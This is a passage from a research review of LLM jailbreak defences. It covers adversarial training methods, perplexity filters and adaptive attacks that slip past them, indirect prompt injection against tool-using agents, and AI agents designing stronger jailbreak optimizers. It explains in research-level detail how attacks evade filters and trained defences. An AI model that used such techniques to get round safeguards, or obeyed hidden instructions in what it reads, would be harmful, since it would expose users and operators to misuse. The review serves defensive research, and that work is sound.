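One result fits this explanation poorly. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) included refusal training with no attack as a comparison, and it cut GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 20% to 4%. This training pushed the model away from harmful answers as well as towards refusals, and Llama-3 had already learned to refuse most plain requests. The starting model and the form of the training evidently matter too.

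Their own method, latent adversarial training, perturbs the model's hidden states, the intermediate numbers between input and output, at four layers spread through the network. They reasoned that these layers represent meaning more abstractly than embeddings do, so one perturbation may stand in for many wordings. On Llama-2, Sheshadri and colleagues combined the method with continuous training and matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes. Processor time, which is closer to what a developer pays for, was about 36 times lower.

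### Refusal as a direction

Continuous and latent training still need a small search for every example. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, removed even that. They built on a finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that refusal in chatbots depends largely on a single direction in the hidden states. The direction at a given layer is simply a difference of averages:

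r = average hidden state on harmful prompts − average hidden state on harmless prompts

Yu and colleagues found that GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN (Liu) and hand-written jailbreaks all shift harmful prompts roughly along −r, so the model treats them as harmless. When they reset the component along r to its usual value for harmful prompts, the attacks largely stopped working. Their method removes r from the hidden states of harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway. It recalculates r every few training steps from a small sample of prompts, without searching for attacks.

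They compared the methods on Llama-3-8B. The last column counts passes through the model for each training example.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 30% | 0 |
| Refusals only | 28% | 29% | 2 |
| R2D2 | 23% | 19% | 2,572 |
| Continuous | 12% | 16% | 22 |
| Latent | 9% | 21% | 22 |
| Refusal-feature | 13% | 12% | 2.5 |

The second row again resembles what the Maryland group did, and the outcome was much the same. Refusal-feature training gives about as much protection as the other low-compute methods and takes little more compute than ordinary fine-tuning. R2D2 does surprisingly badly against GCG, the attack it trains on, given the 5.9% in HarmBench. But that figure was for a different model, and the inventors of a rival method ran the training here, so the table is better evidence of how much compute R2D2 needs than of how well it can perform. Sheshadri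 and colleagues had released the latent model, which they trained on their own data.

Some GCG prompts still broke the refusal-feature model by steering it into Italian or heavy slang. Yu and colleagues had calculated r using mostly standard English, and they suggested using a more varied sample to calculate it.

### Any attack out of several

*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) counted a request as broken if at least one attack succeeded, because an average over attacks can hide one that nearly always works. On Zephyr-7B, R2D2 failed on 77.5% of requests by this measure, and a released continuous model failed on 70%. R2D2 blocked GCG completely, but persuasive rewordings of the request succeeded 65% of the time.

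MixAT first rewords the harmful request persuasively, then applies a continuous perturbation to the result. It failed on 15% of harmful requests and answered all but one of the harmless requests in a small test, while R2D2 answered 30% of the harmless ones.

With 40 requests, each one changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, and evaluation details can change the results greatly. Xhonneux and colleagues had measured PAIR's success at 40% against R2D2 and 10% against their continuous model. Dékány and colleagues got 7.5% and 42.5%, nearly the reverse. One possible reason is the chat template, which marks where a user's message begins and ends. Xhonneux and colleagues had noticed that R2D2 was robust but unhelpful with the template, and helpful but not robust without it.

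In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argued that all these methods train on too narrow a range of prompts, which is why rephrasing a request in the past tense could still defeat some models. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to generate prompts that might naturally have led to a given harmful answer. For each request they generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 most effective and applied continuous training to those.

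On Llama-3-8B, at least one attack succeeded on 36% of the JailbreakBench requests with the new method, compared with 77% for MixAT, 88% for continuous training and 94% for latent training. Nearly all of the difference comes from one attack, which generates its prompts with the same backwards technique that supplied the new method's training data. No other attack exceeded 4% against MixAT or 8% against the new model. The result shows that the older methods have a large gap in their coverage, but it is weaker evidence that the new one would withstand an attack it was not trained on.

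Researchers have also begun to explain why perturbing a model's embeddings during training protects it against text attacks. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, proved an upper bound on the error of a very simplified transformer under a suffix attack. The bound falls as the perturbations allowed in training grow. It also depends on the embedding matrix, which should stretch its inputs neither too much nor too little in any direction. Adding a penalty for uneven stretching to continuous training improved the balance between robustness and usefulness in tests on six real models. The proof covers only linear regression problems, which are very different from a chatbot's decision about whether to refuse a request.

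The newest method, from October 2026, returns to perturbing the hidden states and aims to make the perturbations varied. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, point out that earlier latent methods push the model towards one kind of failure at a time, usually plain compliance. Their method learns many perturbations at once in an early layer. It rewards each for causing a large, consistent change in a later layer, and rewards the set for causing changes that differ from one another. Some of the learned perturbations lead to role-play, some to computer code and some to other languages, although nobody specified these behaviours.

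They report a harmfulness score from 0 to 100 instead of a success rate. On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG scored 50 with no defence, 6.9 after latent training, 6.2 after refusal-feature training, 4.0 after Hu and colleagues' method and 1.3 after the new one. The improvement was larger on CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks. The new method lowered its score from 23 to 6.3, while the older methods lowered it only to between 19 and 20. On Llama-3-8B, latent training did slightly better than the new method against few-shot attacks. The new method also raised refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests from 10% to 20%, while the older methods raised them to between 27% and 38%.

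Chen and colleagues do not cite "Baseline Defenses", but one of their control experiments nearly repeats it. They fine-tuned Qwen on refusals with no perturbation. This version learned its training examples faster than any other and was far easier to jailbreak than the versions trained against varied perturbations.

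## From 2025: adaptive attackers test the paper's conclusions

In 2023 Jain and colleagues mostly failed to get a working jailbreak past their own perplexity filter. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues succeeded with a stronger attack in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Its last author, Jonas Geiping, also co-wrote "Baseline Defenses".

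Boreiko and colleagues adapted the random-search attack, which did not exist in September 2023, to the windowed filter. They targeted Llama-2-7B, on which AutoDAN (Zhu) had struggled to combine low perplexity with success. The filter reduced the attack's success rate on 50 requests from 90% to 62% and increased the computation required about sevenfold. They cut the search short to save computation, so a longer search might succeed more often. All the prompts they built against the windowed filter also passed a filter that scores the whole prompt.

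However, Boreiko and colleagues set this filter's threshold to flag only 0.1% of ordinary prompts, whereas Jain and colleagues' windowed filter flagged about 9%. The more lenient threshold is much closer to what a company could deploy, but it is also easier for an attacker to evade.

### Gibberish that passes

For most of their experiments, Boreiko and colleagues used a related filter that needs no language model. It looks up how often each token follows the one before it in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. A stretch of eight tokens contains seven pairs, and its score is

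perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p₇)^(1/7)

Each p is the number of times the pair appears in the collection, divided by the number of times its first token appears. The filter adds one to every pair's count so that a pair missing from the collection does not make the score infinite. It blocks a prompt if any stretch scores above 38,276, so a stretch can pass even if each token follows the one before it only once in 38,000 times.

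Gibberish attacks that weren't adapted to this word-pair filter almost always failed. Random search never succeeded, and GCG succeeded at most 3% of the time on any model. The table shows the results after Boreiko and colleagues adapted each attack, averaged over ten models and 300 requests from HarmBench. BEAST is another attack designed to keep its suffix fluent.

| Attack | No filter | Adapted to the word-pair filter |
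|---|---|---|
| Random search | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN (Liu) | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

The two gibberish-style attacks did better here than the readable ones, even though readable text had seemed the natural way past a perplexity filter. The readable attacks did almost as badly without the filter, so it doesn't explain their poor results. All ten models ran with a cautious system prompt, which may explain part of the readable attacks' weakness.

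The adapted suffixes were still far from English. For attacks on Llama-2-7B, their median perplexity over eight-token stretches, measured by the same model, fell from about 784,000 to 56,000. Boreiko and colleagues showed that a filter lenient enough for ordinary users lets through a good deal of gibberish, but like Jain and colleagues, they did not produce suffixes that were both fluent and effective.

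On Vicuna-13B, adapting GCG to the word-pair filter lowered its success only from 70% to 60%. The same basic search had failed in "Baseline Defenses" in 2023, so weak text optimizers were probably not the only cause of that failure. The strict threshold, or the way Jain and colleagues adapted the search, probably contributed.

A stricter threshold helped. When Boreiko and colleagues set it to pass only 95% of ordinary text, it was difficult for random search to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. They acknowledge that blocking so much ordinary text may be unacceptable in practice. The amount blocked would also vary by language. Even the lenient filter blocked 29% of plain requests in German, 38% in French and 69% in Finnish, compared with 0.3% of the same requests in English and none in Chinese or Korean.

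### Does a costly attack count as security?

Boreiko and colleagues wrote that the 2023 result had created "a false sense of security", because it came from weak attacks on models with little safety training. They argued that any filter that uses a language model to measure perplexity also makes a system look more robust than it is. An attacker has to run that model on every candidate prompt, which slows the search, so researchers with a fixed amount of computation find few jailbreaks. Against the word-pair filter, the attack reached the same 62% on the same 50 requests with only 1.5 times the computation of an unfiltered attack. Boreiko and colleagues concluded that the language-model filter had seemed safer only because attacking it took more computation.

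Jain and colleagues had argued that real attackers have limited budgets, so a defence that "dramatically increases this budget is of value". They cited a defence for image classifiers that nobody had broken, although two analyses suggested that this was because attacking it took too much computation. They had also claimed only that the filter worked "with currently available optimizers". Strictly speaking, the retest does not contradict them, because it used an optimizer that was not available at the time.

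In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) take a position closer to Boreiko's. They accept that a system can be secure because breaking it would take more computing power than anyone has, as in cryptography. But they don't consider a defence comparably secure if an attacker can overcome it with a few days of processor time.

The measured attacks took far less computation than even that. A typical attack took 3.4 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations without a filter and 2.3 × 10¹⁷ with the windowed filter. On a processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is about six minutes and forty minutes. An extra half hour would hardly deter an attacker who wants one harmful answer. But a researcher who wants to test 300 requests on ten models would need about 80 days on that processor instead of 12. At this scale, the extra computation mostly burdens the people who test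 the defence, which supports Boreiko and colleagues. A defence that multiplied the computation by a million could deter attackers too.

Boreiko and colleagues also agree with Jain and colleagues on much. They adopted the proposal to measure attackers by their computation, and they credit Jain and colleagues with the point that budgets matter. They count the operations of every model an attack uses, including any judge. They note that this measure is incomplete, because a jailbreak copied from the internet counts as zero computation and nobody has counted the work behind the ready-made template that random search starts from. They also think chatbot providers should consider perplexity filters, since their own filter lowered the success rate of even adapted attacks.

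Jain and colleagues also asked whether an attack developed on a stand-in system would work on a real one with secret parts. Boreiko and colleagues took prompts they had tuned on Llama-2-7B to pass the word-pair filter and tried them on six other models, including GPT-4o and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. The prompts, even those built for stricter thresholds, transferred well to most of the models, but worst to Llama-3.1-405B. The experiment answers only part of the gray-box question, because it tested whether prompts transfer to another model, not whether they get past a different, secret filter.

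Their perplexity measurements suggest that keeping the filter secret could still help. The suffixes adapted to the word-pair filter had a median Llama-2 perplexity of 56,000, while the windowed Llama-2 filter had a threshold of 5,000, so it would probably have blocked most of them. An attacker who guesses the wrong filter may have to search for a new suffix, though one who can keep submitting prompts might work out what gets blocked.

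### Agents that read hostile text

Some language models act as agents, using tools to read email, make payments or control devices. An attacker can manipulate an agent by hiding instructions in text it reads, such as an email or a product review. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences against it, including the perplexity filter and paraphrasing.

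They ran 100 test cases on one agent built on Vicuna-7B and another built on Llama-3-8B. Half of the attacks were meant to make the agent take a harmful action, and half to steal private data. Success is easier to measure here than for jailbreaks, because the agent either carries out the attacker's instruction or does not. The table compares GCG strings made without accounting for the defence with strings adapted to it.

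| Defence | Agent | Not adapted | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama-3 | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama-3 | 8% | 54% |

Zhan and colleagues used AutoDAN (Zhu), which produces readable strings, against the filter. The filter flagged only 1% of these strings, compared with 65% of GCG strings. AutoDAN (Liu) had worked poorly, possibly because agents read much longer inputs than a single harmful request.

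For paraphrasing, they adapted the two-stage attack that Jain and colleagues had sketched two years earlier and demonstrated with a single example. The adapted attack succeeded more than 50% of the time on both agents. Paraphrasing barely protected the Vicuna agent even from attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. Hidden instructions alone had succeeded 56% of the time with no defence, and a good paraphrase preserves the meaning of an instruction, even a malicious one.

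Adapted attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight defences, including training the agent to ignore hidden instructions. But these were white-box tests, and the paraphraser was the same model as the agent. Zhan and colleagues did not test secret defences or combinations of defences, and Jain and colleagues had thought paraphrasing most realistic when combined with a detector. The results therefore confirm the white-box weakness that Jain and colleagues expected. Ji and colleagues' tests of PAIR against a hidden paraphraser are better evidence about secret defences, and their results were discouraging.

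### Twelve newer defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran a broader test on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most of these defences had reported success rates near zero. None of the 12 came from "Baseline Defenses", which Nasr and colleagues cite only in passing. The results are more relevant to that paper's evaluation method than to its particular filters.

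Three of the defences were trained models. Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence, and StruQ, a prompt-injection defence, failed in every test case. A fixed set of attacks had succeeded 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, another prompt-injection defence, but an adapted attack succeeded 96% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues compare these failures to early work on image classifiers, where training on attacks prepared in advance gave little protection against new ones. They say vision researchers achieved meaningful robustness only by generating attacks during training. R2D2 and the continuous methods do this for language models, but none of them was among the 12 defenses the study tested.

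Attackers succeeded without the breakthrough in token search that Jain and colleagues had worried about, which shows that token search can remain difficult without giving a chatbot much protection. Nasr and colleagues still found gradient-based attacks on text unreliable and recommended methods that work with whole passages, such as having a language model propose and revise attacks. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people collectively broke every case in a selected subset of tests, while an automated search broke 69%.

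### Jailbreaks that work through meaning

Two papers from 2026 again show that perplexity filters do little against fluent jailbreaks. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* reports an attack that succeeded 96% to 98% of the time on three models. A perplexity filter did not change these rates, while SmoothLLM lowered them to between 75% and 85%. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, which credits its filter to Jain and colleagues, found that filtering made almost no difference to its attack.

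*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) examined why defences fail in such cases. The audit tested six defences that check or alter a model's input, on six open models. Five faced 100 single-message jailbreaks, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios, most of them from public sources. The sixth, which monitors whole conversations, faced requests spread over several messages. The attackers did not adapt their attacks to the defences, so this was an easier test than the others in this section.

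SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee does not apply to these prompts because it assumes a fragile suffix, which they do not have. Pratap and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 13.3% without a defence and 15.2% with SmoothLLM.

On Microsoft's Phi-4, attack success rose from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the random typos weakened the model's tendency to refuse, which is plausible but uncertain, because they compared 30 combinations of model and defence without correcting for the number of comparisons. Erase-and-Check also appeared to raise attack success on DeepSeek-R1 from 0% to 11%. It is designed only to accept or reject prompts, so it should not be able to make a model less safe, and some of the differences may therefore be noise.

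Their perplexity filter, which they credit to Alon and Kamfonas rather than Jain and colleagues, detected nothing in 3,000 records. Those records cover only 100 distinct prompts, each repeated for six models and five thresholds. The result matches what Alon and Kamfonas had reported for hand-written jailbreaks.

For single-message attacks, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts with no defence, while IBM's Granite 4.1 complied with 56. But DeepSeek-R1, one of the four that refused every prompt, complied with 76% of attacks spread over several messages, even with the conversation monitor running.

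### Better optimizers, designed by AI

Jain and colleagues' most important open question was whether anyone could build much better optimizers for text. In *Claudini* (March 2026), researchers gave this task to AI agents. The agents designed programs that search for jailbreaks, rather than writing jailbreaks themselves. They had access to more than 30 existing attack methods and could test their designs.

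One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that judges whether messages are safe. The best existing method got 47.5% of 40 new harmful requests past it, while the best methods from two separate runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 75% and 80% past it. Every method had the same computing budget, so the improvement came from searching more efficiently. This is a problem for any defence that relies on attacks needing a lot of computation, because a better optimizer can reduce the amount needed.

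The other main target was the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, the trained defence that Nasr and colleagues had also broken. The best agent-designed methods succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning. The agents had developed these methods on smaller, unrelated models, using random strings of tokens as the target output. In this test, an attack only had to make the model print a particular word, a narrower goal than getting detailed harmful instructions.

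Most of the gains came from combining and tuning known techniques. When the researchers gave Claude only GCG and internet access instead of the full collection, its best method performed much worse. They regard their results as a lower bound on what such agents can do, and argue that any new defence should have to survive such automated attacks. The new optimizers still need full access to the target model. They also search only for a suffix that produces the desired output, whether or not the suffix is fluent, so they do not directly address the combined goal of fluency and attack success that defeated GCG in 2023.
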